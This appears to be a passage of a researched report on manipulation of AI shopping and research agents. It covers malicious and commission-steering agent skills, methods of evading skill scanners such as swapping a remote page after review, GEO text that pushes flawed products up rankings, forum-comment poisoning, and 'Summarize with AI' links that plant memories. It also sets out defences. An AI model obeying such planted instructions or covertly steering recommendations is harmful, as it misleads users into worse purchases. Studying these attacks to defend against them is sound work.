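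The evidence for letssendit is weaker than for money-radar. Its ClawHub listing, *let's send it*, describes 40 seats at fixed tiers, an escrow that refunds everyone if the seats don't fill, and "fair distribution" of the tokens. Unit 42's report contradicts that last claim, but it includes no transaction records that would confirm either version, and it mentions multiple launches without saying how many agents took part. An undated copy of the listing shows one installation in total. This doesn't disprove the scheme, because agents may have installed the skill later or obtained its instructions some other way, but there is no public evidence that it was large.

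Unit 42 also writes that every case passed existing detection tools, but this is only partly true of letssendit. VirusTotal, which runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, rated it benign. ClawHub's own scan marked it suspicious and recommended a review, though people could still install it.

Another skill, Bob P2P, targeted the agents' owners. SecurityWeek's *Autonomous AI Agents Provide New Class of Supply Chain Attack* describes how the skill posed as a marketplace for software services. Its instructions had agents store the private keys to Solana wallets in plain text, buy worthless $BOB tokens and send the payment through the attacker's infrastructure. The attacker promoted the skill on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the name BobVonNeumann. Dan Regalado of Straiker, the security vendor that found it, says that the method includes publishing a benign skill first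 to build credibility, and that the compromise spread between agents without further human action. The article doesn't report how many agents were affected or how much money was lost.

### When a commission is advertising

Many skills earn commissions openly. *AffiliateMaster*, a skill on ClawHub, advertises "FTC-compliant disclosures" along with tools for creating and tracking affiliate links. ClawHub's scan rated it benign with high confidence. The person who installs it supplies the login details for the affiliate networks and presumably collects the commission.

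*Syndicate Links*, a skill listed on ClawHub, is harder to judge. Its listing offers to turn an agent into "an affiliate earner", so the person installing it knows its purpose. But ClawHub's audit found that the skill instructs the agent to replace direct links with tracked ones whenever it recommends a product, with no step for telling the user. The example workflow also opens an affiliate account and applies to join a programme automatically. ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious, and the listing showed no installations.

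| Skill | Who earns the commission | What the person taking the advice learns | ClawHub's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| money-radar | The skill's publisher | Possibly nothing, unless they read the audit page | Appears safe to install |
| Syndicate Links | Whoever installs the skill | Nothing, unless the installer adds a disclosure | Suspicious |
| AffiliateMaster | Whoever installs the skill | That a link pays a commission, if the disclosures work as advertised | Benign |

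Syndicate Links received a harsher verdict than money-radar, although both led agents to use tracked links without clearly disclosing this to the user. This may be because Syndicate Links also stored a reusable key on disk, a familiar security problem, while money-radar asked for no credentials.

For someone who installs Syndicate Links on their own agent, the commission is more or less a discount on their own purchases. But when a company installs it on an agent that serves customers or staff, those people may never see the listing. The commission therefore has to be disclosed to the person relying on the advice, at the time they get it.

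Commissions may also become part of the protocols that agents use to shop. Snyk's *acp-affiliate-attribution* (2026) audits a skill for developers working with affiliate_attribution, a proposal connected to OpenAI's checkout specification. Attribution means recording which referrer gets credit for a sale. A standard checkout field for this could let merchants and auditors see who earned a commission, which is hard when the only trace is a code inside a link. The field wouldn't by itself disclose the commission to the buyer, and it wouldn't stop the commission from influencing the agent's recommendation.

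A reasonable line between advertising and abuse is whether the user knows about the commission before choosing and can get a direct link instead. In its advice on Syndicate Links, ClawHub similarly recommends an explicit disclosure before any tracked link, and direct links unless the user opts in. The agent also shouldn't present its advice as impartial if the commission decides the ranking. This condition matters most because disclosure alone may do little to change what people buy, but it is also the hardest to check from outside.

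### Counting the malicious skills

Most of the malicious skills that researchers have catalogued steal data or credentials and don't involve commissions. The best-known campaign, ClawHavoc, came to light in February 2026. Its skills typically included instructions for the agent or the user to install a supposedly required program. The program was an infostealer, malware that collects passwords, keys and crypto wallets.

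Published counts of malicious skills differ widely. Koi Security's ClawHavoc disclosure documented 341, according to Unit 42. The security company Antiy counted 1,184, according to *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers counted malicious skills of every kind. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), from the security vendor Snyk, reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984 collected by 3 February. Straiker found 71 among 3,505.

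These numbers measure different things. Snyk counted only skills that its staff had confirmed by hand, and it hadn't finished checking everything its scanners flagged. It also counted a skill again if someone republished it under another name. Repeated uploads can greatly inflate a count. Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that two accounts had published 81 percent of them. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the same collection in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, which left 193 skills, and could confirm only 148 of those as malicious.

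The Snyk and Straiker figures both come to about 2 percent of the skills examined. Bitdefender reported about 17 percent for the skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks, perhaps because it used a different sample or a broader definition. None of these shares describes ClawHub today, since Yang and colleagues later collected more than 85,000 skills from it. The attacks have continued, and Li and colleagues describe a July 2026 campaign that reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it.

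### What the scanners catch

ClawHub responded to the February reports by scanning skills with VirusTotal and its own ClawScan, and announced a partnership with NVIDIA on 1 June. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners, including four that public marketplaces use, on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The table shows the results for fixed rules alone and, for scanners that use a language model, the results with the model that scored best overall.

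| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rule engine | Fixed rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Fixed rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Fixed rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Agent using GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
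| skillscan-security (community) | Fixed rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-vetter (community) | Agent using Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Fixed rules are poor at detecting harmful skills because much of the harm is in ordinary sentences, such as a request to download a program before starting. A language model can recognise the harm in such sentences, but it also flags harmless skills that read a password to log in to their own service.

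The false alarms matter more in a real marketplace than in the test, where most skills were malicious. If 20 of 1,000 skills were malicious, close to the 2 percent in the early counts, Cisco's scanner with Qwen3.6 would catch 19 and flag about 174 harmless ones, so nine out of ten warnings would be wrong. NVIDIA's scanner recommended against installing 45.8 percent of the ClawHub skills for which Yang and colleagues could get results. People who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

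A single verdict is also less stable than the averages suggest. Yang and colleagues ran each scanner three times on one set of real skills, with the same model and settings. AI-Infra-Guard gave inconsistent verdicts for 64.3 percent of the skills and skillspector for 57.4 percent.

Even when a vetting tool detects that a skill steers recommendations, it may still approve the skill. Skill-vetter had 177 misses across all three models, and in 151 of them its report identified the harmful content but still let the skill through. Some of those skills contained instructions to bias evaluations towards one vendor, which skill-vetter treated as dishonest output rather than a security threat. AI-Infra-Guard also found instructions that biased company valuations, but dismissed them as a compliance issue. ClawHub's review of money-radar accurately described the referral links and then called the skill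 safe.

The category closest to affiliate steering in Guo and colleagues' tests is content manipulation, which they define as putting biased or false content into an agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8 percent of the skills in this category, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1 percent. Sentry's scanner in its full mode caught over 91 percent of each type of attack, but it also flagged 937 of 4,000 harmless skills. Only one of the 703 real malicious skills involved content manipulation, so the detection rates for it come almost entirely from skills the researchers generated. Nobody has measured how well scanners detect hidden commissions specifically.

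A clean antivirus result means even less for these skills. VirusTotal caught 99.3 percent of the real skills that delivered malware but only 21.6 percent of the whole benchmark. All 65 of its engines passed Syndicate Links, as expected, because affiliate links aren't malware.

### Changing a skill after the scan

Some publishers deliberately evade scanners. Known methods include making a file too large for the scanner to read, encoding text to hide it, describing a harmful step in plain language, and spreading harmful behaviour across several skills that each look harmless. Publishers can also keep the harmful part on a website, which is especially troublesome because the website's owner can add it after the scan.

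The Hacker News reports that AIR, a security company, demonstrated this by publishing a skill advertised as building landing pages with a Google design tool. The skill sent agents to an outside page for setup instructions, and at first that address led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script was harmless and only sent the user's email address to AIR.

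AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed the number, and AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace when it published the result. Whatever the true number, skill scanners can be bypassed. Three weeks earlier, another security company, Trail of Bits, bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on the skills.sh marketplace. It concluded that a scanner checks a fixed package, but an attacker can keep changing the package until it passes.

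Running more scanners doesn't solve this, since they all examine the same submitted files. The scanners also disagree about what those files contain. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* cites research in which seven major scanners agreed on fewer than one in 500 of their combined flags.

### A vetting procedure for deployers

Scanners can remove known malware before a person reviews a skill. After that, the deployer has to check the skill by hand. money-radar is a useful test case for each manual check because automated review had rated it safe.

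Vetting starts with the publisher, which should be a named company or person with a working website, a history outside the marketplace and some way to hold them responsible. An anonymous account should be enough to reject any skill that gives financial advice or handles money. A record of harmless skills is weak evidence, as Bob P2P shows, and so is popularity. AIR got its skill into a repository that already had about 36,000 stars on GitHub, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts. A known publisher may still earn commissions, so the remaining checks apply to them too.

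Next, the reviewer should read every line of every file, including scripts and reference documents, as Unit 42 also recommends. In a skill that recommends products, they should look for referral codes, named brands and words such as "always" or "only" near a link. They should also ask whether the user's task needs each instruction. Comparing banks doesn't require a tracked link, so a reviewer who asked this would have caught money-radar, but only if they translated the Chinese. If a file is encoded or too long to read, the reviewer should not install the skill. Yang and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner missed some malicious skills because their instructions exceeded its size limit.

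A language model can do a first reading if the deployer tells it what to look for. Yang and colleagues added guidance to skill-vetter's instructions, and its overall score improved in eight of nine tests. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set of 150 harmless skills fell from about 66 to 9. A deployer could also instruct the reviewer to reject any text that favours a particular seller, although the study has no separate result for that kind of steering. Price is no reason to skip this step, since the original skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6 and 51 cents with GPT-5.4.

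The next check is to list every outside address the skill uses. Snyk's team found instructions or code loaded from remote addresses in 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills and in 21 percent of the malicious ones. By those figures, roughly one in seven skills with this feature was malicious, compared with about one in fifty overall. Most malicious skills didn't have it, so its absence is weak evidence that a skill is safe. If the remote material is stable, such as setup instructions, the deployer can save a reviewed copy and point the skill to it. Exchange rates have to stay live, but the software can accept only the numbers and discard any links or instructions that arrive with them. money-radar fails this check because its publisher could change the product list at any time.

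A skill can declare what access it needs, but Li and colleagues explain that the standard doesn't require the agent's software to enforce the declaration. The same skill runs in isolation on Anthropic's Claude API but may run with all of the user's privileges in Claude Code, where isolation is now optional. The deployer therefore has to set the limits in the software that runs the agent. A skill that compares transfer services, for example, needs to read certain websites but doesn't need the user's files, a command line or a wallet. A mismatch between the declaration and the skill's files is a reason to stop and ask why. For instance, letssendit's marketplace entry listed no required credentials, although its files called for an API key.

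Before giving a skill access to real accounts, the deployer should run it with dummy data and record its network connections. Unit 42 advises treating any connection missing from the skill's documentation as a warning. This check catches hidden uploads, but it would have missed money-radar, whose instructions named the domain it contacted. For skills that recommend products, the deployer should also record the links that the agent shows to users. An ordinary script can remove referral codes or replace each link with the merchant's own address. This removes the publisher's commission but doesn't correct a ranking that the publisher has already slanted.

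The deployer should repeat the review whenever a skill or a remote page it uses changes. A skill's files can be pinned in the same way as a tool's metadata. Remote pages need a separate scheduled check against the saved copies, because they can change while the skill's files stay the same. Automatic updates should be off. Moltbook's own skill regularly downloaded new versions of its instructions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that this gave the site's operator a way to hijack the agents of 1.5 million users. An organisation with many agents can keep approved skills in an internal collection and block installation from anywhere else, so that one review covers all its agents.

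Vetting a stranger's skill takes much longer than installing it, and most of the work must be repeated with each update. For a task as narrow as comparing transfer fees, the deployer may find it quicker to write a page of instructions instead.

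## Recommending products from pages that sellers write

Even when an agent has no third-party skills installed, sellers write much of what it reads about products. In the money-transfer example, the services state their fees on their own pages, a comparison site earns commissions from some of them, and anyone can post in the forum threads. The services, the comparison site's operator and the forum posters can all influence the agent's answer without access to the agent.

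### How a recommendation is put together

The agent turns the user's request into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns candidate pages. Many systems then use a reranker, a smaller model that scores the pages for relevance and passes on only the best few. The language model reads those pages, ranks the services it found and writes the answer.

A seller's text can affect every step after the query. Its wording helps determine whether the search engine finds the page and whether the reranker keeps it. The model then treats the seller's claims as facts when it compares products, and it can repeat the seller's phrases in its answer.

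The order of the search results also strongly affects what models recommend. For *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected Amazon's top ten results for products in 15 categories and had four models rank them. The models mostly kept the order they were given, and the product listed last never reached the top five.

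The researchers then added text to the last product's listing and revised it according to how the ranking changed. The most effective additions imitated either a shopper reasoning through the options or a customer describing a purchase. With the best approach, the product reached first place in 80.3 percent of trials on average and the top three in 86.6 percent. The imitation reasoning worked better on GPT-4o and Claude 4, while the imitation reviews worked better on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3.

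A real seller would find this harder, because the researchers knew which rival products the model would see and could query it repeatedly. Newer models have since replaced all four. The experiment also doesn't show that shoppers were worse off, since some products in last place may deserve a higher rank. Jin and colleagues are concerned about small businesses that search engines rank so low that few people see them.

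### Where optimisation becomes deception

Some GEO helps the user. For example, a transfer service that lists its fee, exchange-rate margin and delivery time in a plain table helps the agent answer correctly. Misleading GEO makes a product look more suitable than it is. Sellers may also use hidden instructions to try to command the model directly.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, divide the abuses into seven techniques. The examples here apply them to a transfer service.

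| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsupported fit claim | The page promises cash pickup in Manila, which the service doesn't offer |
| Caveat omission | The page advertises "no fee" and leaves out the exchange-rate margin |
| Relevance flooding | Awards and customer numbers crowd out the price |
| Authority laundering | The service presents its own page as an independent buyer's guide |
| Evidence padding | The page refers to vague benchmarks or unnamed experts |
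| Salience manipulation | Headings repeat the questions that users are likely to ask |
| Model-directed instruction | Text addressed to AI assistants tells them to rank the service first |

Not everything in the table is dishonest in itself; a page of questions and answers, for example, is a good way to present accurate prices. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) write in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. An agent can't observe intent, but it can check whether other sources support a claim, who published the page, and whether the page leaves out an important limitation.

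### SafeGEO: promoting products that don't fit

Wen and colleagues measured whether the user got a worse recommendation, whereas most earlier GEO research measured whether a page became more visible. They wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six product types, including baby monitors, air purifiers and office chairs. ChatGPT's shopping research feature found about 20 candidate products per request, along with pages about them. The researchers replaced the product names with invented ones.

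GPT-5.5 then split each request into hard constraints, which a product must meet, and weighted preferences. It also recorded each product's attributes from the sources. The tested models saw none of these labels. Each product received a utility score:

U = ακ + (1 − α) Σ wⱼgⱼ − λR

Here κ is the share of hard constraints that the product meets, gⱼ is how well it satisfies preference j on a scale from 0 to 1, and wⱼ is the weight of that preference. The term R penalises problems such as missing evidence or safety concerns. The constants α and λ set how much each part counts.

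Suppose our user needs cash pickup and delivery within two days, and α is 0.5. Service A meets both hard constraints but scores 0.4 on her preferences, so without penalties its utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.70. Service B has no cash pickup but fully satisfies her preferences, so its utility is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.75. SafeGEO still ranks A above B, because it puts products that meet every hard constraint ahead of those that don't, and uses utility only to order the products within each group.

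For each request, the researchers chose three products other than the best one as targets. They counted a promotion as harmful if the target had lower utility than the best product or broke a hard constraint. A "flawed" product can therefore be only second best, so it is important to check separately how often the model's first choice broke a constraint.

The researchers rewrote one seller's page at a time and left everything else the model read unchanged. They created 22 variants of the attack. Some used a single technique, some combined techniques systematically, and eight imitated realistic pages such as buyer's guides and comparison notes. As a control, they wrote a truthful page that used the same ten-line format and kept the product's important limitation. The table compares this control with the average of the eight realistic variants, in percent.

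| Model | Target in top three, truthful page | Target in top three, manipulated page | First choice breaks a constraint, truthful page | First choice breaks a constraint, manipulated page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 79.6 | 16.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 8.1 | 78.3 | 24.2 | 83.7 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 12.7 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 72.6 | 23.0 | 73.4 |

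The largest rise, 83.2 percentage points, occurred when Devstral read a page that combined all seven techniques. But most of the harm didn't depend on outright lies or orders. On Gemma and Qwen, the most effective page was a selective comparison that omitted a limitation and displayed weak evidence prominently. It was more effective than a checklist that falsely claimed the product met the user's needs.

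The manipulated pages seldom pushed the good products out of Gemma's top three. A product labelled as one of the best still appeared there 67.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent under the truthful control. A user who checks all three suggestions therefore has a fair chance of finding a suitable product, but an agent that buys the first suggestion will usually buy the wrong one.

Rewriting the pages truthfully may even have helped. Gemma's first choice broke a constraint 22.7 percent of the time with the original sources and 16.9 percent of the time with the truthful rewrite. Qwen's rate fell from 30.5 to 24.2 percent, while Devstral's rose slightly.

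The misleading text seems to have worked partly by changing which evidence Gemma cited. When the cited evidence shifted towards that text, Gemma missed the product's deficiency in 54.1 percent of cases, compared with 6.7 percent when the evidence didn't shift. Even when it identified the deficiency, it put the product in the top three 58.6 percent of the time. Identifying a deficiency and accounting for it in the ranking seem to be separate steps for the model, so a defence has to cover both.

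These figures are for cases where the agent has already found the manipulated page. The tests used only text and a single request, without the follow-up questions a shopping assistant might ask. Language models created most of the labels, although people audited 60 cases.

### Planting a recommendation in a forum

A seller can also influence the agent through a page that someone else owns. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied agents that run many searches and combine the results into a long report with citations. They found that related questions often lead to the same few pages, so the many searches may dilute any one source less than users might expect.

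Researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17 and 23 percent of the pages retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit and YouTube, and more than half of those pages came from Reddit. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

The researchers then simulated an attacker who adds a comment to one frequently retrieved page. They intercepted the search results, which left the public web unchanged, and appended a sentence of about 13 words promoting an invented business. In one test, Co-STORM's report highly recommended a nonexistent Mexican restaurant in Austin and cited the altered Reddit page.

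The attack's overall success rate is the chance that search returns the altered page multiplied by the chance that the report then names the business. For Co-STORM, these were 60.6 and 50.6 percent, so about 31 percent of all reports named the business. The overall rates for STORM and OmniThink were 37 and 22 percent. The "38–51%" in the paper's abstract covers only the runs in which search returned the altered page.

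In the test where the systems read whole Reddit threads, the attacker altered three pages and used a longer passage. The planted text made up less than 4 percent of what the systems retrieved, but 18 to 31 percent of reports still named the business.

The systems readily recommended an invented roadside assistance company but were more cautious about an invented cryptocurrency. The planted text never reached them in searches about weight-loss supplements, because few public posts appeared repeatedly in the results. In a separate test with 460 varied questions about supplements and similar substances, one altered page led Co-STORM to mention a nonexistent compound in 10 percent of reports.

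The open systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old model. Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on commercial products without posting false content online, so they only counted how often those products cited sites where the public can post. Such sites made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4 percent of OpenAI Deep Research's, so exposure differs greatly between products. The study also didn't measure how long a planted comment would survive moderation. After an early draft became public, moderators of supplement forums reported similar attempts and changed their practices.

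### Copycat shops in ChatGPT's answers

A thief who copies a shop's website benefits from the shop's reputation. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley appointed administrators on 21 January 2026, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026). The clothing company Next bought the brand, and RUSI reports that Russell & Bromley's standalone website came down. Fraudsters set up copies of the site to catch customers who were still looking for it.

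In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks suspected scams, found that ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions linked to some of the copies. Its account also appears in *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a notice from National Trading Standards, the UK consumer protection body. The sites took payment for goods that never arrived, and AI recommendations brought them hundreds of visitors a day. The notice gives neither the number of victims nor their total losses.

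National Trading Standards suggests that criminals "poisoned" the models by planting documents in their training data. The research it cites shows that such an attack is possible, but not that it happened here. Anna Jones of Ask Silver said only that the model may have been poisoned. Live search is a simpler explanation, since the real site had disappeared and the copies used very similar names. That can't be the full explanation, though, because TechSpot reports that ChatGPT also linked to copies of Dunelm, a home furnishings chain that is still trading.

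The agent has to establish who runs a shop before it considers what the shop offers. A better comparison of shoes or prices wouldn't have solved this problem. Discounts of up to 80 percent would make a fake shop look like the best choice to an agent that ranks by price.

### Whether users notice

The best evidence on whether people notice steering comes from the Princeton e-book experiments, in which the operator instructed the chatbot to promote certain books. A seller's page may instead mislead the model into treating false claims as true. If people often miss deliberate promotion, they will probably find it even harder to spot a recommendation from a model that has itself been misled.

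In those experiments, open persuasion led 61.2 percent of people to choose a sponsored book, compared with 22.4 percent of those who used the search engine. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models they used, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7 percent of participants chose a sponsored book and only 14.6 percent reported any bias. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but participants still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often with the chatbot as with search.

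Most participants never suspected bias, but those who did were usually right about its target. In the group that faced open persuasion without labels, they correctly identified sponsored products 80.1 percent of the time. With a "Sponsored" label and advance warning, the average score for identifying sponsored products, which counted people who noticed nothing as zero, rose from 17.9 to only 35.1 percent. The label and warning made no clear difference to what people chose, and 55.5 percent still picked a sponsored book. A label discloses the commercial interest but doesn't help people judge whether the book suits them.

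To find out whether people valued their choices less, the researchers let them swap the book for $1. In each group, between 30.3 and 38.7 percent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, including the one that had seen labels. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

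The experiment therefore found no clear sign that persuasion left buyers worse off. But the test was crude, because it measured whether buyers valued a book at more than a dollar, not whether they would have preferred another. Real sponsors, unlike randomly chosen ones, may also pay for promotion because their products are expensive or weak. A worse choice of money transfer service costs the user a measurable amount every month.

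### Checking claims before ranking

Wen and colleagues tested five changes to the model's instructions. The table shows how often (in percent) the target still reached the top three, averaged over the eight realistic variants.

| What the model had to do | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 79.6 | 78.3 | 90.9 |
| Require clear support for important claims | 64.5 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
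| Give reasons and citations for its top choices | 64.6 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Compare claims across all sources | 68.1 | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Ignore instructions found in sources | 77.4 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
| List supporting and conflicting evidence before ranking | 49.9 | 39.1 | 73.2 |

Listing the evidence first worked best, with a reduction of up to 39.2 percentage points. It also improved the overall ranking on Gemma and Qwen, but not on Devstral. Asking for reasons and citations made the results worse on two of the models. This is worrying because many users treat citations as a sign of quality, and a model can easily cite the seller's page in support of the seller's claim. Ignoring instructions in the pages made little difference, because most of the manipulated pages contained none.

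Even in the best result, the target reached the top three far more often than in the truthful control. A deployer could also have the model fill in a table showing whether each product meets each requirement, with a source for each entry, and have ordinary code remove any product that fails one. SafeGEO didn't test this, but it would address the cases in which Gemma recognised a deficiency and recommended the product anyway. For our user, the code could remove every service without confirmed cash pickup and then sort the rest by how many pesos arrive.

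This approach does little harm to honest sellers whose products other sources have already covered. A new company, however, may have only its own website to support its claims. If the agent marks those claims as "unconfirmed" instead of false, the user can decide whether to look further.

### Demoting optimised pages

A search provider can try to keep manipulated pages from reaching the model. Li and colleagues built GEO Defender to do this. They trained its reranker on pairs of pages and their GEO rewrites, teaching it to rank each rewrite below both the original and another relevant page. A further rule discourages it from reordering ordinary pages. To handle rewrites that get through, GEO Defender gives the language model written lessons drawn from earlier successes and failures.

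The tests covered seven GEO methods, four of which the system hadn't seen during training, and five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, the share of answers that used the rewritten page as a source fell from 50.32 to 6.20 percent. The models used slightly more of the ordinary pages than before, and answer quality barely changed. A filter for unusual wording only reduced the share using the rewritten page to 50.03 percent, and a general safety warning reduced it to 46.98 percent.

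A provider that can deploy only one of the system's two parts should choose the reranker. On GPT-5.5, the reranker alone reduced the rate from 45.45 to 10.06 percent, and the model still used ordinary pages almost as much as before. The written lessons alone reduced the rate nearly as much, but the model then used fewer ordinary pages.

Manipulation explains only part of the starting figure of about 50 percent. The standard system passed five of ten pages to the model, so the model would have used an unaltered page some of the time too. The tests used general search questions, so they don't measure how many bad purchases the defence would prevent.

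This defence could seriously harm honest sellers. The rewritten pages in the tests kept the facts of the originals, so the 6.20 percent may also indicate how often an agent would use an accurate page whose owner had hired a GEO consultant. The benign pages in the tests hadn't been rewritten this way, so the reassuring results for them don't show how the defence would treat such a page. Before using such a reranker, a provider should test it on truthful but optimised pages and measure how many it screens out.

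Another approach is to compare the candidate products. Li and colleagues describe SCI-Defense, which looks for manipulated products by combining how surprising the text is, whether its meaning is coherent, and how it differs from the other candidates. The comparison is the most promising part, because it could reveal that a seller has left out a limitation all its rivals mention. But it could also flag an honest seller, because a product with a real advantage also looks different from its rivals. Surprise is a weak signal, since Zhang and colleagues found that their planted text was more fluent than ordinary forum posts.

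### Independent sources and verified identities

The agent can look for support from people with no stake in the sale, but it shouldn't simply count web pages, because ten searches may return the same Reddit thread and a seller may own several review sites. It should count sources by who wrote them and treat a forum comment as one person's unverified claim.

Blocking public posting sites stops an attack that relies on them. When Zhang and colleagues did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a quality score out of five fell only from 4.30 to 4.26. They argue that the score doesn't measure the value of first-hand experience, which is plausible, but the measured loss is small. Small sellers whose reputation depends on customers' posts are the most likely to lose out. A reasonable compromise is for agents to use forum posts to find products,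 but never to confirm a price, a safety claim or a web address.

The agent should check the address against a trusted source, such as a list the deployer maintains, an official register or the website of the brand's known owner. For Russell & Bromley, that owner was Next. An old list would have pointed to a site that no longer existed, and the agent should then have reported the problem instead of searching for the closest match. National Trading Standards recommends checking the domain for misspellings or extra characters and looking for the registered company's details. These checks are useful for a person about to pay, but a thief can copy company details onto a fake site, so the agent should compare them with an outside record.

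Authorised resellers and new shops may be missing from such a list. The agent can still show them to the user as unverified, as long as it can't pay them until someone has checked who they are.

### Keeping advice apart from sales

The operator can reduce its own influence by hiding sponsorship information from the model that makes the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* shows why this isn't enough if another part of the system chooses the questions. In one example, a simulated shopper comparing two pairs of headphones is asked to choose between comfort and battery life, but cares most about a feature that the question leaves out. The shopper truthfully answers "comfort", so the recommender picks the more comfortable pair. That pair has a utility of 0.525 for this shopper, and the other has 0.760.

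Across 40 test cases, a question designed to favour the sponsor raised the share of sponsored choices from 40 to 70 percent. It made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none. Telling the model that asked the questions that the platform would benefit from a sale, while asking it to stay helpful, changed no choices. The products and preferences were artificial, so the percentages don't describe real shops. But they show that the operator has to keep sales goals out of the questions as well as the ranking.

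The study also tested a cautious check that approved a recommendation only if it would suit every set of preferences consistent with the shopper's answer. After a slanted question, the check approved the sponsored product in only 4 of the 16 cases where it was the best choice. Asking a neutral question from the start worked as well and was simpler. An honest sponsor with a good product loses little from a neutral question, though it can no longer pay to have the conversation slanted in its favour.

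## Summarising untrusted text and protecting memory

After comparing the transfer services, the agent summarises what it read in a few lines, and the user decides based on that summary. Omissions are harder for her to catch than false statements. If the summary leaves out a service's exchange-rate margin, for example, she has no claim to check.

Summaries can be wrong even without an attacker. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that over 50 companies were involved, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies.

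Someone other than the user can also influence a summary by hiding instructions in the source text. Infostart's *Rejtett parancsokkal is vezérelhető a mesterséges intelligencia, és súlyosak a következmények* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes an online exam at Alcorn State University in which the history professor Jason Gibson hid a line in white text asking AI systems to work Madagascar into an essay on the industrial revolution. Madagascar appeared in 32 of 35 students' answers. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show which systems the students used. But a similar hidden line in a contract could instruct an assistant to leave out an unfavourable term, as Infostart points out, and the summary would contain nothing odd to alert the reader.

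### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The recommendation poisoning that Microsoft reported in February 2026 uses a summary to change an assistant's memory, the facts and preferences it saves for later conversations.

A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its blog. The button links to an AI assistant, and the link's address contains a prompt that the assistant runs when a reader clicks. The prompt contains a request for the summary the reader wanted, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the reader has forgotten the button.

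The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshots of this process, which use a fictional website. The assistant's saved entry listed the site as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. Because the assistant had saved a request from the company behind the site as the user's own preference, any later answer based on it would look like ordinary personalisation.

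Microsoft found these prompts in links from 60 days of email traffic. The businesses behind them were in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. Companies need little skill to do this, because a free software package called CiteMET supplies ready-made buttons. The Decoder also mentions AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links.

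Microsoft counted only attempts and doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instruction. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The search also covered only links sent by email, so 31 is not an estimate of how many companies use the technique.

### Whether planted memories change answers

Later experiments help show what a successful attempt could achieve. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested six current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the models always chose from the same ten articles, and only a short memory about the user changed.

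When the memory included the user's liking for a certain publisher, the models cited that publisher among their first three sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often than with no memory. The size of the effect varied. GPT-6 Astra's rate for right-leaning publishers rose from 24 to 78 percent, but the change for Claude Opus 5.5 with left-leaning publishers could have been due to chance. An irrelevant memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference.

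Hagar placed the memories in the system directly and studied news sources, so the experiment doesn't measure attacks or purchases. But a statement that the user likes a publisher closely resembles the entry in Microsoft's screenshot, and Hagar included no instruction to act on it.

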